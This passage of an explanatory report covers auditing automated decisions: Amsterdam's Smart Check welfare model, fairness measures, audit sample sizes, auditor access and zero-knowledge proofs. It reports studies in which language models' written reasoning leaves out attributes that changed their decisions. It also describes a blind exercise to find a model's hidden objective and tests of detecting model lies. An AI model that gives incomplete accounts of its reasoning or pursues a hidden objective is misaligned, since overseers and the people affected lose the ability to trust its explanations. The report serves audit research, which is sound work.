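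The opposite error is to blame a factor that the model does not use. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple model that included race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation can use race to imitate a score that does not use it. Her point concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores. Whether its mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants is a separate question that can be answered without an explanation of the model.

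### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is itself an output and may leave out some of what influenced the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They gave the models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and looked for attributes that changed decisions but were seldom cited in the reasoning. They found at least one such attribute for every model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debts as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable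 in the other.

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those involving gender or ethnicity consistently favoured women and minority applicants. A difference of 3.7 points is small for one applicant but amounts to 3,700 decisions across 100,000 applications. The results are imperfect because editing an application may change more than the intended attribute, and because another language model classified whether the reasoning cited that attribute, with 84 per cent accuracy against human judgments. All seven models tested date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for later models.

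*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict how the models will answer altered versions of the same question. In a task about people's incomes, the explanations were no more likely than usual to be badly misleading about race, sex or age, but they were 1.6 times as likely to be badly misleading about education. These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because reasoning can be informative in general and still omit a factor that changes a few percent of decisions.

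It is also unclear whether training models to reason at length makes their explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the test tried only one kind of influence on their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned factors in a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart on the loan task. Models also differ a great deal. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 per cent. An auditor therefore has to test the model that the city uses, on the city's own task.

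*Position* (2026) describes one such test, in which an auditor changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. If the city's agent writes that it recommends suspending payment because two documents are missing, the auditor can resubmit the file with both documents included. If the agent still recommends suspension, the stated reason was false or incomplete. To find an omitted reason, the auditor has to change details that the reasoning doesn't include, such as the applicant's name.

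Auditors with white-box access may eventually be able to check an explanation by looking inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared the internal components that mattered when models made a decision with those that mattered when they reported on it. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported faithfully and 0.08 for those that did not. Scores varied so widely within the faithful group that the method could easily misjudge any one model.

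Agents add a further difficulty because an explanation may have to identify one step among many. Mahale applied two rules for finding the decisive step to 60 simulated runs of the four-step agent described earlier. Under the first rule, the decisive step is the one at which the outcome became inevitable, which was the final action in every run. Under the second, it is the step whose own content made the difference, which was the retrieval of the fact in 52 runs. Both rules are defensible, so an organisation that blames a particular step should state which rule it used.

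### Interpretable models or tested explanations

Rudin thinks organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated to understand. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the affected person can't tell whether her case is one of them.

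Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Yet the list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

The main argument for complex models is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee observe that these models often give the best predictions on large modern datasets. Accuracy also matters to the people affected, because a less accurate model may send a larger number of honest applicants to an investigator. Those who accept complex models don't have to trust explanations blindly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. Agreement would make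 explanations easier to use, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

Much of the dispute depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, which the city could measure by having the firm train an interpretable model and a black box on the same data. Rudin says the difference is usually small when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as ages, amounts and counts, as they are in most fraud models. She had not come across a high-stakes task that needed a black box, although she concedes that good interpretable models take more work and expertise.

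Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule is hard to object to for a benefit score, since the burden of reporting is small compared with the harm of a wrongly stopped payment. Her case is less convincing for systems that read letters or medical reports, a task that no short list of rules could handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to address this problem by building language models that are interpretable from the start, on the grounds that a model's written reasoning is not coupled to the computation that produces its answer.

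A readable model can still be unfair. The three rules for predicting arrest treat young men differently from young women, which many people would reject, but everyone can at least see the difference and object to it.

### What the woman learns and what an auditor must check

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes explaining the outcome of one decision from explaining the process behind the system. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* also treats auditors as a separate audience, who may need a different level of detail from the people affected. The table applies this to a letter the city might send.

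| Statement in the letter | What the woman can do | What an auditor must check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents were missing | Show her receipt if she handed them in, which would lower her score to 0.50 | Do the stored inputs match her file, and has the city lost other people's documents? |
| Your recent move raised your score the most | Argue that moving house is no sign of fraud | Which reference did the city use, does the result recur, and is moving a proxy for ethnicity? |
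| With one more document, you would have been paid | Supply it and ask for a new decision | Does the archived model return 0.55, and does the current version also pass her? |
| An investigator reviewed your case | Ask for someone else to review it | Did the investigator open the file, and how often do investigators depart from the score? |

A good letter therefore helps the woman even if she never learns how the model works, because it gives her a fact to correct, a reason to dispute or a document to find. But the city writes the letter, and she cannot test most of it or see the pattern across other people's cases. The EU AI Act gives her a right to an explanation, but only of the decision in her own case.

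## What can an audit of outcomes show about discrimination?

To find out whether the city treats people like the woman worse than others, an auditor has to count outcomes across many applicants and compare groups. Amsterdam did this several times while building Smart Check, its tool for screening welfare applications, and later let journalists check the results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the screening and send fewer applications to investigators, with a larger share of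 them containing real errors, and to do this without bias against vulnerable groups.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that people can understand fairly easily. The model flagged applications for further investigation if they scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged case merited investigation, a second investigated it, and an official from another department made the decision.

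The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of them had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had been more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

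The city then reweighted the training data, making some old cases count more than others. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal averages for migrants and others could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had already asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate.

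In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, the register to April to July.) Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November, and Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

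Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose that half of the training cases are investigation-worthy, and that a training case with a score of 0.56 has a 56 per cent chance of being so. If only 7 per cent of the people the model later screens are investigation-worthy, and the populations are otherwise alike, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. A higher threshold would have kept many honest applicants from being flagged, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

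### Four measures of the same model

Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depends on the measure of bias. The table shows its results per 100 applicants in each group, reconstructed from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published.

| Result | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: flagged and investigation-worthy | 20.88 | 35.36 |
| False positives: flagged but not investigation-worthy | 13.70 | 17.68 |
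| True negatives: neither flagged nor investigation-worthy | 39.28 | 22.61 |
| False negatives: investigation-worthy but not flagged | 26.14 | 24.35 |

An auditor can calculate at least four measures from these numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | All flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone who is not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% |
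| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ all flagged people | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | False positives ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong had a 43.88 per cent chance of facing an investigation, compared with 25.86 per cent for Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. A critic could cite this gap in false positive rates as proof of bias against foreigners. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, with 33.33 per cent of them false, compared with 39.60 per cent of flags on Dutch applicants. A defender could use these false discovery rates to argue that, if anything, the model flagged Dutch applicants too often.

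### Why the measures conflict

The two groups have different base rates, meaning the share of people who are investigation-worthy. In the table the base rate is 47.02 per cent for Dutch applicants and 59.71 per cent for the others. (Both are so high that the table probably doesn't describe a normal intake of applications.) For any group,

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR,

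where p is the base rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model flags.

Suppose the city built a model with a false discovery rate of one third and a true positive rate of one half for both groups. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 30 people and wrongly flag about 15. Only 40 of the 100 had done nothing wrong, so the false positive rate would be 37 per cent. Among 100 Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 24 and wrongly flag about 12. Here 53 had done nothing wrong, so the rate would be 22 per cent. Different base rates therefore produce different false positive rates, even though a flag is equally reliable for both groups.

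This conflict became famous in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. ProPublica reported that in Broward County, COMPAS had given higher-risk ratings to about 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, but to 23 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In the same data, 37 per cent of the Black defendants and 41 per cent of the white defendants with higher-risk ratings did not reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Later that year Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that when base rates differ, such measures can't all be equal across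 groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

Smart Check had the same problem. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened an existing gap, which the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants. The formula rules out closing all the gaps while the base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes, but a more accurate model could narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

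### Choosing a measure

Statistics can't determine which of these gaps is worst, because each measure reflects a different idea of what the city owes people. Equal flag rates mean that every group faces the same scrutiny, whatever its recorded error rate. Equal false discovery rates mean that a flag justifies the same suspicion in every group. Equal false positive rates mean that people who have done nothing wrong run the same risk of being flagged, whatever their group.

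The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) bases the choice on whether developers are worried about who gets selected or about who suffers errors, whether they trust the labels, and whether the system punishes people or helps them. If a system provides help, the worst error is usually missing someone who needs it, so the handbook recommends comparing false negatives. For systems that could hurt people, such as fraud models, it recommends comparing false positives.

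For Smart Check, the city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Another advantage of the false positive share is that an auditor can calculate it without knowing whether the people the model did not flag were investigation-worthy.

But this choice made the first model look less biased against honest people than it was. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, but their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The two measures differ because the false positive share also counts people who deserved investigation, and there were more of them in the non-Dutch group. For a flag that can delay someone's income, the false positive rate seems the better main measure because it shows the risk to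 people who have done nothing wrong. An organisation should at least publish the underlying counts, so that people who disagree with its choice can calculate other measures.

It should also choose the measure before it sees the results, or it can pick whichever one makes the model look best. The handbook advises developers to discuss the definition with stakeholders, including a representative sample of the people affected. Amsterdam did consult the Participation Council, but the council mainly objected to using the algorithm at all, and no choice of measure could resolve that objection.

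### How many people an auditor needs

Small gaps take a surprising number of people to detect. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of another, which is the same relative gap that Amsterdam found between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (statisticians call this chance the power of the test) at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With groups of equal size, the formula in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the number needed in each:

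n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87] ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

If 10 and 13 per cent are false positive rates, the auditor needs 1,770 people in each group who had done nothing wrong. To find them, given the base rates in the table above, the auditor would need about 3,340 Dutch and 4,390 non-Dutch applicants.

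The pilot was much smaller than this. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of men, and the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it would wrongly flag 24.4 per cent of women. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, the city would have needed about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. A pilot with 800 of each would miss it more than four times in ten. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and people working on the project wanted about 12 more months of testing. They were probably right that the pilot couldn't settle the question, but more testing would have exposed more applicants to a model that might be biased.

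Discrimination against small minorities is especially hard to detect. Even with unlimited data on the majority, an auditor needs nearly 1,000 people from the minority to detect a rate of 13 per cent against the majority's 10 per cent. If the city has only 200, the minority's rate has to reach roughly 17.5 per cent before the auditor has the same chance of detecting the difference. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if 90 per cent of all people get the adverse result, a group of fewer than about 35 can never show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the system rejects all of them.

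A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) also warns. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment, sensibly treats any comparison with less than 80 per cent power as inconclusive. But it also tolerates gaps of up to 5 percentage points, so 13 per cent against 10 per cent would pass.

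Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations auditing themselves might reverse the usual test and assume the model is unfair until the evidence shows that it is fair. A small sample would then count against the organisation instead of in its favour. Auditors can also pool data from several years, or from several cities that use the same system, if the system and the population haven't changed much.

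### Equal totals can hide unequal parts

Barcelona's public employment agency uses a commercial platform to search for candidates, whom its staff then shortlist for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these two figures would have reported that the process was fair to women.

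The results were different when the audit looked at parts of the process. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00 and 11.87 per cent. In both cases the women's rate was less than 80 per cent of the men's, so it fell short of the four-fifths rule, a common US benchmark for adverse impact. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Comparing shortlisting rates could not have revealed this gap, because a rate can't be calculated for a group with no one in the data.

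The audit could not determine what caused these gaps. The agency keeps no record of the keywords its staff search for or their reasons for excluding a candidate, the vendor did not disclose how its platform matches people to jobs, and the data did not include skills or experience. Any of these factors could account for part of the gaps.

Looking at many subgroups also produces false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level should expect about one significant result even if the system is fair. Chance is unlikely to explain all of Barcelona's results, because in 12 of 20 sectors the vacancies matched to women had significantly lower salaries than those matched to men. Still, one person can appear in the data many times, so half a million records are somewhat weaker evidence than half a million separate people would be. That caution applies especially to non-binary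 candidates, who account for only 285 records, about 10 of which led to a shortlist.

### Bad labels, missing data and drift

All the error measures assume that someone knows who was really investigation-worthy. Amsterdam's handbook says that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets, but the city admitted that its labelling for Smart Check was open to subjective interpretation. Modest errors could change the result. If investigators had wrongly labelled one in ten of the non-Dutch true positives in the table, the correct false discovery rate for that group would be 40 per cent instead of 33.33, and the model would no longer appear to favour non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS data have a similar weakness because they record arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

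Auditors often have hardly any labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The system was a simple set of rules based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The agency had investigated only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the study, so the paper compares flag rates instead of error rates.

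The agency also did not know which students had a migration background. The national statistics office supplied only aggregate figures, such as the percentage of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Holstege and colleagues used software to sort the students into clusters with very different flag rates, without using data on origin, and then used the aggregate figures to estimate the share of students in each cluster who had a non-European background. In the most heavily flagged cluster, the rules rated 50 per cent of students as high risk, and an estimated 41 per cent had a non-European background. In the least flagged cluster, the figures were 3 and 10 per cent.

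This is a useful way to find groups that need a closer look when an organisation can't lawfully collect sensitive data or has chosen not to. But totals don't show whether the flagged students within a cluster were the ones with a migration background, and Holstege and colleagues stress that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself. Partial data can also mislead. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of records lacked the candidate's gender, so the results for women could be wrong if those candidates fared differently from the rest.

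Results also go out of date, because a model's error rates change when the population, the staff or the software changes. Engineers call this drift. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, so the smaller gap may partly reflect tougher competition instead of fairer treatment. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring between formal audits. Smart Check supports this, since the model that passed the city's bias test showed the opposite bias within months.

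### Checking the city's numbers from outside

Outsiders could verify much of this because Amsterdam took the unusual step of running journalists' tests on its real data. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from handing over applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore wrote the tests and sent them to the city, which returned only totals. The results covered eight ways of dividing applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. They were enough to recalculate all four measures and discover the bias against parents.

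The weakness of this arrangement is that the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not fully reproduce its own analysis. For example, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

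Losing the split matters because a model tends to do better on cases it has already seen. If some training cases end up in the test set, the model looks more accurate than it is, and gaps between groups may look different too. The city could have avoided this by keeping a list of the applications in each part, or the seed and code that produced the split. It would also need the seed and code to replay a decision.

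### What group statistics mean for one applicant

Equal rates across groups don't mean that the woman was flagged correctly, and equalising rates can leave honest people worse off. Amsterdam could have equalised the false positive rates in the table by wrongly flagging 9.5 more of every 100 Dutch applicants, without helping anyone. An auditor should therefore look at how high the rates are as well as the gap between them.

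Amsterdam's handbook distinguishes group fairness from individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. The two can conflict. If the city lowered the threshold for one group to equalise flag rates, two applicants with identical files could get different results because of their nationality.

An unequal rate doesn't prove that the woman's own flag was wrong, or even that the city broke the law. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages one group can be justified if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But strong statistics can shift the burden of proof to the city, as they did to the state in the Roma pupils' case.

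## What access does an auditor need, and can a model be checked without being revealed?

Few auditors get the access that Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who assess the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. An auditor who asks for more has to explain what the extra access would reveal. The organisation being audited may be able to prove some facts about a model without handing it over.

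### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. They distinguished access to the model from outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results and help from the developer's staff. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also counts logs and monitoring results as audit evidence. The table applies these categories to the woman's case.

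| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Scores for applications that the auditor submits | Whether changing one fact, such as nationality, changes the score | Whether some untested application gets an absurd score |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a language model's words | How close the model came to the opposite answer | Most of what produced those probabilities |
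| White-box | Parameters, internal calculations and the ability to train the model further | Which inputs the model uses, and how strongly | What "fraud" meant in the training data, and what the investigator did |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, data, logs and conversations with staff | Who approved the threshold, and how many flagged people were honest | Whether the documents describe the model that is running |

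An investigator's access tends to depend on their role. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical investigator with white-box access as the model's owner, with grey-box access as an organisation that deploys someone else's model, and with black-box access as a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident.

### What testing from outside misses

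If each of Smart Check's 15 inputs could take ten values, there would be 10¹⁵ possible applications, and an auditor who tested 1,000 a second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. Black-box tests can therefore prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions about the model, they can't prove there are none.

An auditor with the parameters can search more efficiently by calculating how the score responds to each input and using that to adjust the inputs towards the worst failures. Examining the model's internal calculations can also give evidence that no list of examples could. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. Test conversations might turn up no examples, but the next one could. If nobody can tell from the model's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is much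 better evidence that it doesn't pander. An auditor could look for traces of an applicant's ethnicity in the same way.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which teams with different access looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team with the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query it did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but a single exercise is weak evidence, and the comparison can't show whether the parameters or the training data made the difference.

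Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor compared with more data and more computing power. For their first test, they trained 1,650 small models with varying gaps between two groups' average outputs. They then trained another program to act as the auditor and estimate each gap from a limited number of queries. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing program was reasonably large. Adding access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see.

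Access mattered far more in a second test, where the auditor had to tell genuine answers from false ones. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no outputs, the auditor stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers added roughly another 0.11.

The third test was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 100 replies and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 replies and no internal access. An auditor with both 3,000 replies and internal access scored 0.98. But on kinds of lies absent from the auditing program's training data, the average score was only 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

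*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a reasonable case that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Google went further when it lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

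Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor who suspects discrimination in a benefit score should ask for more decisions before asking for parameters. The auditor also needs the city's files, because false positives can't be counted from outputs alone. Outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable kind for decisions like the woman's, though much of the debate has been about the model.

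### Safeguards for black-box audits

A black-box audit assumes that the auditor meets the same system as the public. Several safeguards make it possible to test this assumption.

The simplest is an independent sample of real decisions. A welfare rights group could collect decision letters from claimants, and an auditor could submit the same facts to the city's system and compare the results. If a share x of the answers given to the auditor differs from what the public received, the chance that k letters reveal at least one mismatch is

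1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

If 2 per cent of letters are mismatched, checking 50 letters gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch, and checking 150 gives a 95 per cent chance. As with a replay, a mismatch can have innocent causes, so the auditor also needs the model version and the input values from the log.

Auditors can also use prior knowledge, meaning cases whose correct answer they know from another source. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, proved that this protects the audit only if the auditor keeps those cases private. They also simulated audits with up to 5,000 queries. When the task was to recognise whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness that could escape detection shrank to almost nothing as the number of queries grew. For harder tasks, including predicting employment from census data, some unfairness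 could still go undetected at every audit size they tried. Predicting welfare fraud is surely closer to the employment task, since even investigators disagree about what counts as fraud.

Repeated checks can catch drift that a single audit would miss. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition with independent samples. Several auditors, such as hospitals or charities, each query a language model with their own private cases over many rounds. For each of two groups, they share only the number of people they asked about and the number who received a positive decision.

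Adding up the auditors' counts is better than comparing their separate estimates. In a simulation, 20 auditors each estimated a disparity on a scale from −1 to 1. The middle 90 per cent of their estimates spanned 0.14 when their samples were alike and 1.81 when the samples differed strongly. In the second case, many auditors got the direction of the disparity wrong.

Pooling creates a new risk because an auditor may be dishonest. Under this design, each auditor gives less weight to colleagues whose counts are inconsistent from round to round. On two datasets and two language models, this weighting reduced the error in the estimated disparity by up to 78 per cent on average compared with having no defence. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, a moderately or very unfair model never passed as fair. Nearly fair models were harder to judge correctly. The design also assumes that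 dishonest auditors don't coordinate with one another.

### An audit that hides its questions

In August 2026 Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, described an audit in which the organisation answers a long list of questions without learning which answers count:

1. The auditor and the organisation agree on a large set of cases.
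2. The organisation runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the cases and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor compares the groups in the sample. It also checks the answers to a few cases whose true outcome it knows independently.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which entry was fetched. Roughly, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted position and 0 everywhere else. The organisation multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the products. Every product except the wanted one is zero, so the total is the wanted answer, still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

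Any false answers then have to be spread across the whole set of cases, so the known cases are more likely to expose them. The table gives the chance that 50 known cases will expose an organisation that tries to conceal half of its actual disparity. Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances by applying their formulas to models they had trained on real datasets.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary black-box audit | Oblivious audit |
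|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, by race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS data, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement varies between audits. With five known cases, the chance for COMPAS by race falls to 21 per cent. The hate speech audit does badly because the disparity is tiny and the smaller language group makes up only 8 per cent of the cases. The set of cases must also resemble the organisation's real work, or a pass is weak evidence about its decisions on real people.

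Answers can be retrieved fast enough for auditing. It took about a thousandth of a second to retrieve an answer from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold roughly a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte database.

### Proving facts about a hidden model

An organisation can also offer mathematical proof instead of access. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly but reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, divide the research into proofs of training, of testing and of inference. Together with an initial commitment, these could cover the woman's case in four steps:

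1. **Commit.** The firm publishes commitments to its training applications and, once training is finished, to the model's parameters. It can't swap either of them later without detection.
2. **Prove the training.** The firm proves that running the declared training procedure on the committed applications produces the committed parameters.
3. **Prove the answer to an audit question.** An auditor sends a small program that counts, say, how often the model flags honest people in each group. The firm runs it on the hidden data and model, then returns the counts with a proof.
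4. **Prove the decision.** The city proves that the committed model returns 0.60 for the woman's inputs.

To make such a proof, software first turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers. In hundredths, the simple two-input model from earlier gives the woman 30 + 5 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 60. Every operation needs an equation, even rounding. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the software supplies a remainder r such that

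2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 7 ÷ 3, the left side is 17, and the correct answer of 2 leaves a remainder of 5, which is allowed because it is less than 6. An answer of 3 would need a remainder of −1, and an answer of 1 would need a remainder of 11, so both fail.

A neural network produces millions of such equations. The software encodes all the values in polynomials and commits to them, and the checker asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the checker picks from 10⁷⁵ numbers, the chance that a wrong polynomial matches the right one at a random point is at most 1 in 10⁶⁹. Extra random values mask these values so they don't reveal the parameters.

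### What ZkAudit achieved

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built the first three steps into a system called ZkAudit. They tested it on small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. Because the proofs need whole-number arithmetic, they compared each image model's accuracy with that of the same model trained normally.

| Task | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with provable training |
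|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Identify 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Identify 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The film recommender, trained on about 900,000 ratings, was as accurate as its ordinary counterpart. Producing a proof took much longer than checking it. For one of the image models, proving a single training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

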